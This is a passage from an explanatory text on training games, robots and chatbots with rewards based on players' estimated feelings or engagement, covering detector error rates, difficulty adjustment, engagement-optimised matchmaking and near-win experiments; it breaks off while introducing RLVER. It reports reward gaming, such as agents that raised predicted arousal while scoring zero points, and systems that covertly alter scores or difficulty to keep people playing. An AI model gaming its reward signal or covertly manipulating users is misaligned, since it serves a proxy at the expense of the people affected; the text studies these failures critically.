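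Released products have a larger version of this problem because users decide whether to give feedback. Most messages get none, as the scarcity of hearts on Meta's chatbot showed. Suppose 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are content and 200 are unhappy. If 1% of the content users and 10% of the unhappy ones leave a rating, the company receives 8 good ratings and 20 bad ones. So 71% of the ratings are bad, although only 20% of users are unhappy. Collecting ratings from more users would not correct this error if the response rates stayed the same.

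Training on these ratings favours the people and situations that produce them. If unhappy users mostly leave without giving a rating, the product looks better than it is. A company can measure this bias by inviting a random sample of users to rate their conversations, though some of them will decline.

### When most alarms are wrong

Suppose a game's frustration detector raises an alarm in 80% of frustrating moments (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 80% of the rest (its specificity). Those rates are generous for a program watching people who aren't posing. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, adults name the emotion correctly in about 80% of a standard set of photographs.

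Now suppose that players are frustrated in 10% of moments. Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are frustrating and 900 are not.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not frustrated | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms are right, or about 31%. False alarms outnumber true ones because players are calm far more often than they are frustrated. If players were frustrated half the time, 80% of the same detector's alarms would be right, so a test with equal numbers of frustrated and calm moments overstates how reliable the alarms will be in live use. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 90% of moments, compared with 80% for the detector.

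Noisy estimates from such detectors can still be useful on average. If players are frustrated in 10% of moments on one level and 15% on another, the detector will raise alarms in 26% and 29% of moments. Over 10,000 independent moments on each level, that gap is nearly five times the error expected from chance. A designer could learn which level frustrates players more, even though most of the individual alarms are false.

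However, averaging removes only random errors. In a third level, players might be frustrated in just 10% of moments, but some might scowl because they are concentrating hard. If that raised the false-alarm rate from 20% to 24%, the detector would report frustration in 29.6% of moments. This level would then look worse than the one where players are frustrated more often, and collecting more data wouldn't correct the ranking.

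The defence is weaker still if the game becomes easier at every alarm, because 180 of its 260 interventions will go to players who weren't frustrated, some of whom were enjoying the challenge. It will also miss 20 frustrating moments. This is worthwhile only if helping a frustrated player does more than 2.25 times as much good as an unneeded change does harm (180 unneeded changes ÷ 80 needed ones). An optional hint might meet that standard because a player can ignore it, but secretly weakening a monster might not.

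The alarms also become less reliable as frustration becomes rarer. If the changes work and players are frustrated in only 5% of moments, the share of correct alarms drops from 31% to about 17%. Waiting for two alarms in a row would raise the original 31% to 64% if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a player who scowls in concentration will probably still be scowling three seconds later.

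If the system loses reward every time it detects frustration, about 69% of the penalty comes from moments when nobody was frustrated. The system can then learn to reduce the penalty by removing whatever makes people look frustrated, including the difficult parts they like.

### Checks before a model becomes a reward

- **Test it on new people and new content.** Report the result for each game or type of conversation, because an average can hide one where the model is close to guessing.
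- **Test it on ordinary moments.** Include those with no clear change, keep frustration as rare as it is in real use, and report what share of the alarms is right.
- **Try to fool it with lookalikes.** Include people who are concentrating, tired or laughing at something off-screen, and see how often the model mistakes this for the target feeling.
- **Compare errors between groups.** Check beginners and experts, different cultures and languages, and people who rarely leave ratings. A model that misreads one group will train the system to serve that group badly.
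- **Compare it with independent evidence.** If observers supplied the labels, ask the people themselves how they felt. If the labels came from self-reports, look for another sign that doesn't depend on them.
- **Take signals away.** Cover the camera or mute the microphone. The model should report that it is uncertain, and the system should then do nothing drastic.
- **Let a program chase the score before real users are involved.** When Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues (2024), in *Affectively Framework*, rewarded game-playing agents only for predicted arousal, the agents raised it and scored zero points in all three games. If people who watch the result wouldn't call it a success, the model isn't ready to be a reward.

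## How games adjust to a player's estimated state

In most adaptive games, designers write rules that change the difficulty during play when a player seems bored or frustrated, a practice known as *dynamic difficulty adjustment*. These games don't optimise a score. Other systems calculate which difficulty will keep people playing longest. In a few research programs, the reward is the player's predicted arousal. These programs optimise feeling most directly, but they have been tested least on people.

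| Approach | What picks the next change | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules triggered by trouble or falling play | A designer's rule | Live players, about 330,000 in the largest test |
| Adjustment to anxiety or heart rate | A designer's rule applied to body signals | Live players, in small studies |
| Electronic Arts' difficulty method | A calculation of expected rounds played | Live players of a mobile game |
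| Electronic Arts' matchmaking method | A calculation of who will stop playing | Simulated players built from match records |
| Arousal as the reward | A learning program | Recorded arousal traces, with software playing the game |

### Rules that step in

Many of these rules draw on *flow*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for full and enjoyable immersion in an activity. Mi and Gao (2025) explain in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that flow occurs when a game's challenge matches the player's skill. Players become anxious when a game is too hard and bored when it is too easy, so designers try to keep the difficulty between these extremes.

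Hunicke and Chapman, in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, describe an early system of this kind, called Hamlet, which they built into the software behind the shooting game *Half-Life*. Hamlet looks for "flailing", when a player repeatedly gets into fights without the health or ammunition to survive them. It treats damage as random. If a player loses μ health points per second on average, with a standard deviation of σ, the total loss over t seconds roughly follows a bell curve with mean tμ and standard deviation σ√t. For a player with z health points left, this gives:

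Chance of running out of health = 1 − Φ((z − tμ) / (σ√t))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has 45 health points left and loses 4 per second on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Over nine seconds the expected loss is 36 points and the standard deviation is 18, so the chance of running out is about 31%. A health pack worth 18 points would cut that chance to about 7%. The formula assumes that damage is independent from one moment to the next. This is doubtful in a fight, because a player caught in the open tends to take several hits in a row.

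When the risk is high, Hamlet's design allows it to leave a health pack nearby or spoil the enemies' aim. It can also weaken enemies who haven't appeared yet. Players are less likely to notice this, but its effects are less certain. The designer decides how tense the game should be. A "comfort zone" policy keeps health around 50%, while a "discomfort zone" policy keeps experienced players at 15% or 20% most of the time. Hunicke and Chapman's paper proposes but doesn't report a test in which players would wear heart-rate monitors. The system would count as a success if players survived longer and were just as aroused.

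In *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, Guo, Thawonmas and Ren (2024) criticise the field's "unhealthy reliance on Flow theory" and propose starting from the game's goals instead. A match between challenge and skill doesn't fully explain why people play. For example, it doesn't easily explain the woman who gave five stars to a game she had lost 39 times in a row.

Other rules respond to how long people play. In Mi and Gao's system, if a player spends less and less time on one challenge, the program treats it as too hard and eases it. If playing time falls from one challenge to the next, the program treats the game as too easy. One hundred volunteers tried seven small games, each from a different genre, with and without the system. Average playing time and scores on an engagement questionnaire were higher with the system in every genre. The volunteers were all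 aged 19 to 29. Playing time can also fall for reasons unrelated to the game, such as a player stopping for dinner.

The largest test of such a rule took place in a free mobile puzzle game in which players match coloured pieces. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses the experiment, which the game's unnamed developer ran on about 330,000 people who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. The developer randomly chose 42% of them to get easier boards, with more pieces of the same colour side by side. The less someone had played, the easier the boards became. On the first day, the chance of winning a round was 51% for this group and 37% for the others. The next day, 32.2% of the group played again, compared with 29.5% of the others. Over a month, the group played about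 ten more rounds each than the others, which the researchers describe as a roughly 20% rise in engagement.

The players with easier boards also spent more money, although the company had expected the opposite. They were less likely to buy help in any given round, but they played more rounds and were more likely to pay at the game's "gates", where players must wait five days or pay to continue. This is good evidence that easier boards bring people back, but weaker evidence that they relieved frustration, because the rule detected only low activity, and some of the players who returned may have been trying to play less.

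### Adjusting to the body

A rule can also use signals from the player's body. *Multi-Input CNN-LSTM deep learning model for fear level classification* summarises a study in which 15 people solved anagrams and played a ping-pong game while sensors recorded their heart activity, skin conductance, muscle activity and skin temperature. The researchers trained models to sort anxiety into three levels, using the players' own ratings as labels. The best model was right 88% of the time on recorded data and 78% in live play. Players performed better and found the game more rewarding when the researchers set the difficulty by anxiety rather than by score.

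Such comparisons can show whether the sensors are worth using, but they are uncommon. In *User Experience With Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Methods for an Affective Exergame*, Darzi, McCrea and Novak (2021) note that many studies found physiological signals better than scores for classifying a player's state, but few checked whether players had a better time as a result.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025) compared three versions of a game, and players reported the least negative emotion in the one that adapted to their heart rate. Their heart rates also seemed to fall further in that version, but the difference between the three was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). Each version lasted less than a minute on average, so the study can't show whether the benefit would last through a whole evening of play.

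### Calculating how to keep people playing

The rules so far respond when a player is in trouble, but they aren't based on a calculation of how much help would be best in the long run. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) at Electronic Arts (EA), a large game publisher, set out to calculate this in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*. They tested their method in a mobile match-three puzzle game with more than 200 levels.

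The researchers represent a player's progress as a graph. Each point is an attempt at a level, such as the fifth attempt at level 30. A player who wins moves to the first attempt at the next level, and one who loses moves to the next attempt at the same level. After a win or a loss, the player may instead quit, which the researchers define as not playing for seven days. They estimate the chances of quitting after each outcome from past players at the same point.

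Nothing in this calculation estimates a feeling. Two people on their fifth attempt at level 30 count as being in the same state, even if one is furious and the other is absorbed. The researchers chose to maximise the total number of rounds a player will ever play. For attempt t at level k, the expected number of rounds from then on, including the current one, is:

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − a) × R(k + 1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − b) × R(k, t + 1)

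- w is the chance of winning the round, which the system controls within limits.
- a is the chance of quitting after a win.
- b is the chance of quitting after a loss.

(The paper's printed equations have R(k + 1, t) in the middle term, but in its text and graph winners move to the first attempt at the next level, as they do here.) The objective is to choose w at every point to maximize R(1, 1), the total from the start of the game.

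The researchers solve this by *dynamic programming*, working backwards from the end of the game. Once the values of the next level and the next attempt are known, they can be used to choose w for the current round. If (1 − a) × R(k + 1, 1) is larger than (1 − b) × R(k, t + 1), a win leads to more play than a loss, and the system should offer the easiest board allowed. If it is smaller, the system should offer the hardest, and a medium board is never better than both.

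### A two-level example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A game has two levels, and the system can set the chance of winning anywhere from 20% to 80%. After a win, 10% of players quit. After a first loss at a level, 20% quit, and after a second loss, 60% do. Finishing the game leads to no more rounds. A third attempt counts as one last round, and the calculation stops there. (Xue and colleagues use the same device, but with a limit of 30 attempts.)

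| Point in the game | Future rounds after a win | Future rounds after a loss | Best board | Expected rounds from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, attempt 2 | 0 | 0.40 | Hard | 1.32 |
| Level 2, attempt 1 | 0 | 1.06 | Hard | 1.84 |
| Level 1, attempt 2 | 1.66 | 0.40 | Easy | 2.41 |
| Level 1, attempt 1 | 1.66 | 1.93 | Hard | 2.87 |

In the bottom row, a win leads to an average of 0.9 × 1.84 = 1.66 more rounds, because 90% of winners go on to level 2. A loss leads to an average of 0.8 × 2.41 = 1.93. So the best plan is to start the player on a hard board, offer an easy one after the first loss, and make the final level as hard as possible.

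This plan produces 2.87 rounds per player, compared with 2.41 if every board had a 50% chance of winning. But only 21% of players would beat both levels within two attempts each, compared with 44% on the 50% boards, so the plan gets more play partly by making people fail. The result also depends on how players react to losing. If 40% of them quit after a first loss instead of 20%, it would be best to open with an easy board.

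In a game with 200 levels, most players are far from the end, so the end has less influence on the choice of board. But a retry adds a round at any level, so hard boards can increase the number of rounds played wherever few players quit after losing. Xue and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a system that counts rounds won't rush players to the end by making everything easy. They don't report how often the live system chose hard boards.

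### The live test

The system changed the puzzle game's difficulty by choosing which of 100 starting layouts each round began with. At one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest layout and 15% with the hardest. The system picked at random from the five layouts that best fitted the calculated difficulty. Xue and colleagues wanted a change that players couldn't see, because noticing the help would spoil their sense of accomplishment. Players who noticed it could also have objected.

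The test began two weeks after the game's worldwide release. The control group received the game's usual random layouts, and the treatment group received the calculated ones. In the first month, the treatment group played about 4.4% more rounds on Apple devices and 4.5% more on Android. The gains were 7.0% and 7.9% in the second phase, after the researchers had collected more data, and 7.2% and 6.3% in the third, which had run for about four months when they wrote the paper. Time spent playing rose by 4.4% to 9.0% across the three phases, so people weren't just playing shorter rounds. Spending showed no statistically significant change, perhaps because the players the system kept from quitting were unlikely to spend much anyway.

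The comparison with a control group makes this strong evidence that the method increases play, but the researchers didn't report asking players whether they enjoyed the extra rounds. Designers could also use the calculations more openly. When the system kept recommending easier boards for a level, they could see that the level was too hard for most people and lower its standard difficulty.

### Choosing opponents to stop people leaving

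In a game between two people, the opponent largely determines the difficulty. Matchmaking systems usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer a fair contest. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, also working with EA, proposed pairing players so that as few as possible stop playing. (The title stands for "engagement optimized matchmaking".)

Data from one of EA's games show that a player's chance of stopping for a week varies with their last three results. It was about 2.7% after two losses and a win, 3.7% after three wins, 4.9% after two wins and a loss, and 5.1% after three losses. Suppose a player who has just lost twice meets one who has just won twice. If the player who has been losing wins, the two players' risks of stopping add up to about 7.6%. If that player loses again, they add up to 8.8%. On these averages, a system that wants to keep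 people playing should give the losing player an opponent they will probably beat.

The full method has three parts:

1. A skill rating predicts the chance of each result. In the simulation, every match had a 20% chance of a draw, because about a fifth of real matches were draws whatever the gap in skill.
2. A *logistic regression*, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, predicts whether each player will then go eight hours without another match. It uses the result of the coming match, the results, timing and goal differences of the last ten, and how often the person has played over the past eight hours, day, week and month.
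3. For every possible pair, the system averages the two players' combined risk over the possible results. A matching algorithm then divides everyone who is waiting into pairs so that the total risk is as low as possible.

Chen and colleagues also consider the case where a player's chance of stopping depends only on the next result. They prove that pairing equally skilled players is the best policy if the sum of the two players' chances of stopping is lower after a draw than after one wins and the other loses, and the worst policy if that sum is higher.

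The researchers tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches, not on live players. With 200 to 500 people waiting, it kept about 0.7% more of them after one match than skill-based pairing did. With 100 waiting, it kept slightly fewer. The paper suggests the gain could reach 15% over 20 matches, but this comes from compounding the 0.7%. The simulation drew new players for every round, so it didn't follow anyone through 20 matches.

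The test is also circular. The same formula chose the pairs and determined which simulated players stopped, so the result mainly shows that the matching algorithm works if the formula is correct. The formula may be wrong about causes. People who lose three times in a row may differ from other players in ways that make them more likely to leave anyway, and arranging a win for them would then help less than the formula predicts.

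A later project has a similar limit. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* reports gains of 4% to 6% over skill-based pairing, from an analysis of 5.4 million games on the chess site Lichess. The project's paper, *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, also studies a simplified model in which people leave only after a losing streak. In that model, the best policy matches strong players who are one loss from leaving with weaker players who are in no danger of leaving. This raises total engagement, but it gives the weaker players matches they will probably lose so that the stronger players keep playing.

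### Making arousal the reward

The methods so far maximise play or follow a designer's rule. *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022), from a group at the University of Malta, instead uses arousal as the reward. Software agents learn to drive in a rally game so that their driving matches a human pattern of excitement.

The target is the average arousal trace of 27 expert players, whom the researchers picked from 108 recorded sessions in which players had marked their own arousal. After each action by an agent, the program finds the five most similar moments in the recordings, comparing 32 features of the game such as speed and collisions. It averages the arousal that people reported at those moments, giving closer matches more weight. The result, h, is the predicted arousal at that point in the race. If the target at the same time is t, and both lie between 0 and 1, the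 reward is the average over the race so far of:

(1 − |h − t|)²

If the target is 0.6, a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.81 and a prediction of 0.2 scores 0.36. Squaring makes large misses cost more.

The agents learn through Go-Blend, a method that keeps an archive of situations reached so far, such as "second lap, driving fast, on the left of this bend", with the actions that led to each one. It repeatedly returns to one of them, tries new actions and saves any situation that is new, scores better or takes fewer steps to reach. In experiments, the agents could reproduce the arousal pattern accurately. When Go-Blend favoured situations with a high arousal reward as starting points, it also explored better and produced better drivers. This may be partly because the target came from experts, so following their excitement also meant following a well-driven race.

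The track-building program in *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* earns a similar reward, an approach the title calls "experience-driven reinforcement learning". Given a target trace, such as one that stays as high as possible, it assembles a track from straights, bends, loops and ramps. A software driver completes the track, and the program uses similar recorded moments to predict whether a person's arousal would rise or fall along the way. The reward is:

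R = −D(predicted trace, target trace)

D is the area between the two curves, so a perfect match scores zero and every other track scores below zero. The program built loops and runs of alternating turns to raise arousal, and simple, straight tracks to keep it low. The researchers also grouped the recorded players into beginners, experts whose arousal kept climbing, and experts whose arousal rose early and then faded. The program had more trouble keeping arousal low for the players whose arousal climbed strongly.

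Rewarding the program for matching a particular arousal trace is safer than rewarding it for maximizing arousal, because the designer can include calm stretches and the program loses reward for overshooting. But no one drove the generated tracks in this study. The arousal predictions are based on people who drove other tracks, and may not hold for the generated ones, since someone who found one loop thrilling may be bored or sick by the fifth.

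Live experiments with such learning systems have given weaker results. In *LLM-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Affective Game Adaptation*, Moghaddam, Santilli and Alipour had 46 people play a zombie shooting game that read their facial expressions through the browser. A reinforcement-learning program adjusted the difficulty, the zombies' colour, the background sound and on-screen prompts. People got further in the adaptive versions than in a fixed one. Adding a language model that suggested changes from a fixed list made players feel more engaged and absorbed. But the difference in measured emotion between the two adaptive versions was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

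### What papers and patents show about released games

EA's research and patents have led many players to suspect that its games secretly decide who wins. TechSpot describes an EA patent application, published in March 2021, for a system that predicts how long someone will play and adjusts the difficulty to prolong the session, in some cases in ways "undetectable by the user". EA also holds matchmaking patents, one of which lists a predicted retention rate among the criteria for choosing opponents, alongside skill, location and waiting time, according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent No. 10,610,786*. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't show that the owner uses it.

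A lawsuit alleged that EA adjusted difficulty in Ultimate Team, a mode in its sports games. EA denied this in a public statement, *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*. It acknowledges that it owns a patent on difficulty adjustment but says "that technology never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be." EA also says it would not use the technology to help or hinder players in any online multiplayer mode. By EA's account, the plaintiffs dropped the case after receiving technical information and speaking to EA's engineers. TechSpot had written that EA already used similar techniques in *Madden*, but it gave no evidence.

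The statement is compatible with the live test, which used a single-player mobile puzzle game. Xue and colleagues say that EA used their system in several mobile games, so difficulty adjustment to increase engagement did reach the public. The statement doesn't mention matchmaking, however, and Chen and colleagues report only a simulation, so neither shows whether any released EA game pairs people according to how likely they are to stop playing.

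## What happened when games were tuned for engagement

If flow depends on a match between challenge and skill, people should play longest at moderate difficulty. Researchers call this the *inverted-U hypothesis* because a graph of engagement against difficulty would rise to a peak and then fall. Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013) tested it in two online experiments with a mathematics game, reported in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*. In almost every comparison, people played longer when the game was easier, but they learned most slowly from the versions they played longest.

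### Easier targets, longer play, slower learning

In *Battleship Numberline*, a submarine hides on a number line, for example from 0 to 100. The game gives its position as a number, such as 20, and the player clicks where 20 belongs. In another version, the player sees a ship and types its position. A hit sets off an explosion and earns a gold star. After a miss, the game corrects the player. Nobody wins or loses, and players can stop whenever they like. Most of the play took place during school hours, through a website popular with teachers of grades 4 to 8.

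The first experiment covered 10,478 game sessions and varied the size of the target at random.

| Share of the line the target covers | Guesses that hit | Guesses per session | Time per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 29% | 12.6 | 61 seconds |
| 10% | 43% | 14.6 | 67 seconds |
| 20% | 63% | 17.0 | 72 seconds |

Players with the largest targets made about a third more guesses and spent 18% more time than those with the smallest. These effects are about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much players differ from one another. Players with large targets guessed just as accurately, so the targets didn't make them careless.

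Even with the largest targets, players missed more than a third of the time, so the peak might have been at an easier setting. In the second experiment, with 69,642 sessions, the researchers used targets covering up to 40% of the line, large enough for a click at 39 to count as a hit on 20. They also varied the time limit, the set of numbers and the order in which missed numbers came back. They expected people to lose interest with the biggest targets because the game would be too easy, but they found no point at which making it easier shortened play.

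How long people played depended on more than how often they succeeded. When the game repeated a missed number immediately, players hit more targets but played hardly any longer. More skilled players played longer with 45 fractions of mixed difficulty than with 15 easy ones, apparently because the larger set had more variety.

To measure learning, the researchers tracked how fast errors shrank over the first 30 guesses among the 1,392 players who had made more than 30 guesses with decimals. Errors shrank more slowly with large targets (p = 0.02), possibly because a large target turns a poor guess into a hit, and the game corrects only misses. This evidence is weaker than that on playing time because it leaves out everyone who quit early. It also doesn't show which version taught more in total, since players with large targets tended to make more guesses.

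The results count against the inverted U as a general rule about how long people play. Lomas and colleagues accept that a peak could still exist at success rates above 90%, where they had little data. But earlier theorists had put the peak much lower, one at 50% and another between 25% and 40%. A study of online chess found that people enjoyed games most when they had about a 20% chance of winning. The chess players, however, chose their opponents, saw their ratings in advance and reported how much they enjoyed each game. The pupils had no such information about difficulty, and the researchers measured only how long they stayed. The pupils' typical session also lasted about a minute, too short to reveal boredom that sets in over an evening.

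### Letting an algorithm choose the design

Testing thousands of versions at random is slow. A *multi-armed bandit* algorithm, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines, tries several designs at once and sends more players to whichever is scoring best. *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments comparing such algorithms with random assignment in the design of a game. The algorithms were more efficient and gave fewer people low-scoring designs, which the researchers consider an ethical advantage in education. They also concluded that people must stay involved to make sure the system optimises "the right metric".

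Whether an algorithm spares people a bad design depends on what it counts. Given the number-line results, an algorithm that counted only playing time would settle on the biggest targets available, although pupils learned more slowly with them. It would steer pupils away from the small targets because those would score low.

### Choice, novelty and suspense

*Is difficulty overrated?* (2017), a later study by Lomas's group, used more than 20,000 sessions of an educational game to look for what else might make challenge attractive. In the first of three experiments, some players chose their difficulty level, and others got a random one without being told what it was. Players with a random level were most motivated by the easiest games, while those who chose were most motivated by moderately difficult ones. People who pick a moderate level may be keener or more able to begin with, so choice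 may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a visible difficulty menu can make challenge appealing in a way that a hidden setting doesn't.

A moderate amount of novelty held players best in the second experiment, and suspense in close games helped hold them in the third. The study advises designers to make games that are "not too hard, not too boring".

### Whether players enjoy moderate difficulty more

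Players' ratings tend to peak at moderate difficulty. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) analysed about 1.8 million votes on levels that players had built for a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. Levels of intermediate difficulty got the best ratings in all three.

Two of the three comparisons have weaknesses. In the puzzle game, players rated the difficulty themselves and may have called a level moderate because they liked it. In the racing game, the researchers counted each track's awards, which also depend on how many people play it. The evidence from the platform game, *Super Mario Maker*, is better. The researchers calculated difficulty from how many players failed to finish a level, and enjoyment from the share who gave it a star. Players again enjoyed intermediate levels most, but they also liked very easy ones. They gave more stars when a level was about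 as hard as its label suggested, which fits the finding that people accept difficulty better when they know what they are choosing.

A controlled experiment, reported in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023), found no such peak. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and had 311 people play a small board game against a program. The program aimed to lose by 15 points in one group, draw in another and win by 15 in the third. Everyone in the easy group won their last match and 94% of the hard group lost, yet the groups' enjoyment scores did not differ significantly. When offered another game without extra pay, 20% of the easy group accepted, compared with 29% of the balanced group and 30% of the hard group. Those differences could be due to chance, but they point away from the idea that easier games are always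 more engaging.

The players were paid and played only two full matches, and the game's novelty may have hidden any effect of difficulty. Brändle and colleagues offer another explanation, that people enjoy getting better at something and the program cancelled out any improvement by adapting to it. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because no group of players could see themselves improve.

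Cutting and colleagues also criticise the earlier evidence for a peak. All 28 studies in one review measured the balance between difficulty and skill by asking people about it. That is close to circular, since few people would call a game "too hard" and also say it was more enjoyable than a balanced one.

### Near misses and altered scores

Near misses can keep people playing even when they gain nothing from them. A slot machine that shows two cherries and a lemon pays no more than one that shows three unrelated symbols. *Boosting Engagement With Educational Software Using Near Wins*, by Khajah, Mozer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Kassinove and Schare controlled how often a slot machine produced near misses. People chose to play longer when the rate was about 30% than when it was lower or higher.

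Khajah and colleagues tried the same thing in an online mathematics tutor. After each lesson, a bar showed the student's score, with marks for one, two and three stars. Students needed at least one star to move on. At random, the software raised the displayed score above what the student had earned, to just below the next mark, so the number of stars never changed. The proxy was whether students repeated the lesson.

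In the main analysis of 5,953 students, those who fell just short of their first star were more likely to try again. But when the researchers compared altered scores with unaltered ones, the artificial near wins had no reliable effect. The bar filled in less than four seconds, which may have been too fast to build suspense.

The researchers used repetition as a stand-in for learning, assuming that more engagement leads to more learning. The number-line experiments are a reason to doubt that. The researchers also propose stronger versions, including a made-up ranking against students in other schools and a controller that could lower a displayed score to make a student try again. If these worked, students would practise more but know less about how well they were doing.

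### Hidden help and imaginary help

*Designing Engaging Games Using Bayesian Optimization* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, found a stronger effect from help that players couldn't easily see. Groups of 958 and 201 people played *Flappy Bird*, in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and 325 people played a jumping game called *Spring Ninja*. The researchers paid people to play for a few minutes, then let them stop or carry on unpaid. They searched for the most engaging combination of three settings. Two visibly changed the difficulty, for example by changing the spacing of obstacles, and the third made small corrections to the player's path.

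The open settings made little difference unless the hidden help was on. The researchers think players mistook the game's corrections for their own skill and enjoyed feeling competent. If so, the best design depended on players crediting themselves for what the game had done. But the evidence that players were unaware of the help was only anecdotal, so this remains a hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that *Flappy Bird* is so hard for beginners that wider gaps make little difference to someone who crashes within seconds. In that case, the help might work just as well if players knew about it.

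In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) found that people felt more immersed in a game when they were told, falsely, that it contained adaptive artificial intelligence. The study was small, with 21 people playing two rounds, according to Kerr (2015) in Game Developer. *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)* describes two larger experiments, in which 369 and 100 people solved word puzzles. Those who believed an adaptive program was supporting them expected to do better and kept that expectation afterwards, even though no one received any support.

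Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, note that earlier work found benefits both from adaptation and from merely claiming it. So a company that announces an adaptive mode and sees its ratings rise can't tell whether the adaptation or the announcement caused the rise. To find out, it would need to tell two groups of players the same thing and switch the adaptation on for only one.

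It is also unclear whether players are more engaged when they know about real adjustment. Cutting and colleagues cite studies in which adjustment worked better when players were unaware of it, and another whose results suggest the opposite. If a gain depends on players' false belief in their own skill or in a feature that doesn't exist, it may disappear once they learn the truth.

### Where adjustment helped

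The clearest benefits are in performance, learning and fair competition. Robb and Zhang (2022), in *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game*, review several such cases:

- A table-tennis game projected a virtual table onto a surface and changed its size to help the player who was behind. Scores became closer, and players reported more engagement than without the adjustment.
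- A rhythm game adapted its demands so that people with and without mobility disabilities could play together, using a wheelchair, a dance mat or a standard controller.
- A game for learning Spanish produced better learning when it adapted to students than when it simply became harder over time. Their motivation was about the same.

The Spanish game contrasts with *Battleship Numberline*. Students learned more from the adaptive version of the Spanish game, but a team that looked only at motivation would have found no reason to keep it.

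Results for enjoyment are more mixed. In one study of 90 players, casual players preferred a game that adapted to them, while experienced players preferred one that became steadily harder. Only 19 of the players were casual, however. In a memory game, people performed better when the software set the difficulty but enjoyed the game more when they set it themselves.

Robb and Zhang's own experiment also found that better performance did not mean more enjoyment. The 221 participants dodged meteors and caught stars for 15 minutes. In the adaptive version, the meteors slowed down whenever a player was falling short and sped up otherwise. Players of that version scored higher than those whose meteors stayed at one speed or kept getting faster, but they reported no more enjoyment or flow. The higher scores are partly built in, because the program made the game easier for anyone doing badly.

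These findings concern difficulty adjustment based on players' performance, the kind most people are likely to encounter. In 2023, Cutting and colleagues knew of no commercial game reported to adjust its difficulty based on players' feelings.

### What researchers asked the players

| Experiment | Proxy | What rose | What fell or was hidden | What players were asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-line game | Guesses and playing time | Both, with larger targets | Learning was slower | Nothing |
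| Tutor with near wins | Repeating a lesson | Nothing reliably | The true score | Nothing |
| *Flappy Bird* and *Spring Ninja* | Unpaid play | Play, when help was on | The help | How engaging they found the game |
| False claim of adaptation | Immersion | Immersion | That the game didn't adapt | How immersed they felt |
| Board game | Enjoyment and playing again | Nothing significantly | The program's target result | Enjoyment and sense of control |
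| Meteor game | Score | Score | How the speed was set | Enjoyment and flow |

None of the questions in the last column shows whether players approved of how the game treated them. The pupils in the number-line game were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't go back and ask whether they would rather have learned faster. Cutting and colleagues asked the board-game players how much control they felt they had. All three groups reported a lot, although the program was steering every match towards a margin chosen in advance. Players who learned this might not mind, but their answers about control can't show whether they would, because they gave them without knowing what the program was doing.

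## Training robots and chatbots on emotional reactions

The games in those experiments responded to how well people played, but other systems learn from how people react. Comedy was an obvious place to try this because an audience shows at once whether a joke has worked. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory*, a 2025 review of live comedy systems, describes how the roboticist Heather Knight put a small Nao robot on stage in 2010 to tell human-written jokes. Cameras tracked the audience's reaction to each line, and the program used that reaction to choose the next joke. The review suggests that audiences at such shows may have been judging the novelty of the idea as well as the comedy.

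Later joke-telling robots used reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes one, Reeti, that received a reward when people laughed or smiled. It chose between sounds, grimaces and three types of joke using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation.

In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques and colleagues tried to improve a program that draws simple pictures of animals and objects. A web app showed people the drawings and filmed their faces, and a second program estimated their amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness and concentration. It measured each expression against that person's own average, because people's resting faces differ. This makes the estimates easier to compare, but they still don't show why someone smiled, and a badly drawn cat may get a bigger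 smile than a good one.

In the taxi experiment by Cui and colleagues, the system used live facial reactions to do its task better. It could also judge a robot's handling of objects, which it hadn't been trained on. A smile was evidence that the taxi was doing well, which its earnings measured separately. A robot rewarded for laughs has no separate measure of success, and neither does a chatbot rewarded for making people feel better.

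### How RLVER trains a chatbot

*RLVER*, which comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, replaces the human audience with a simulated user. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 invented conversations in which someone talks about a problem. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user. Each conversation works like this:

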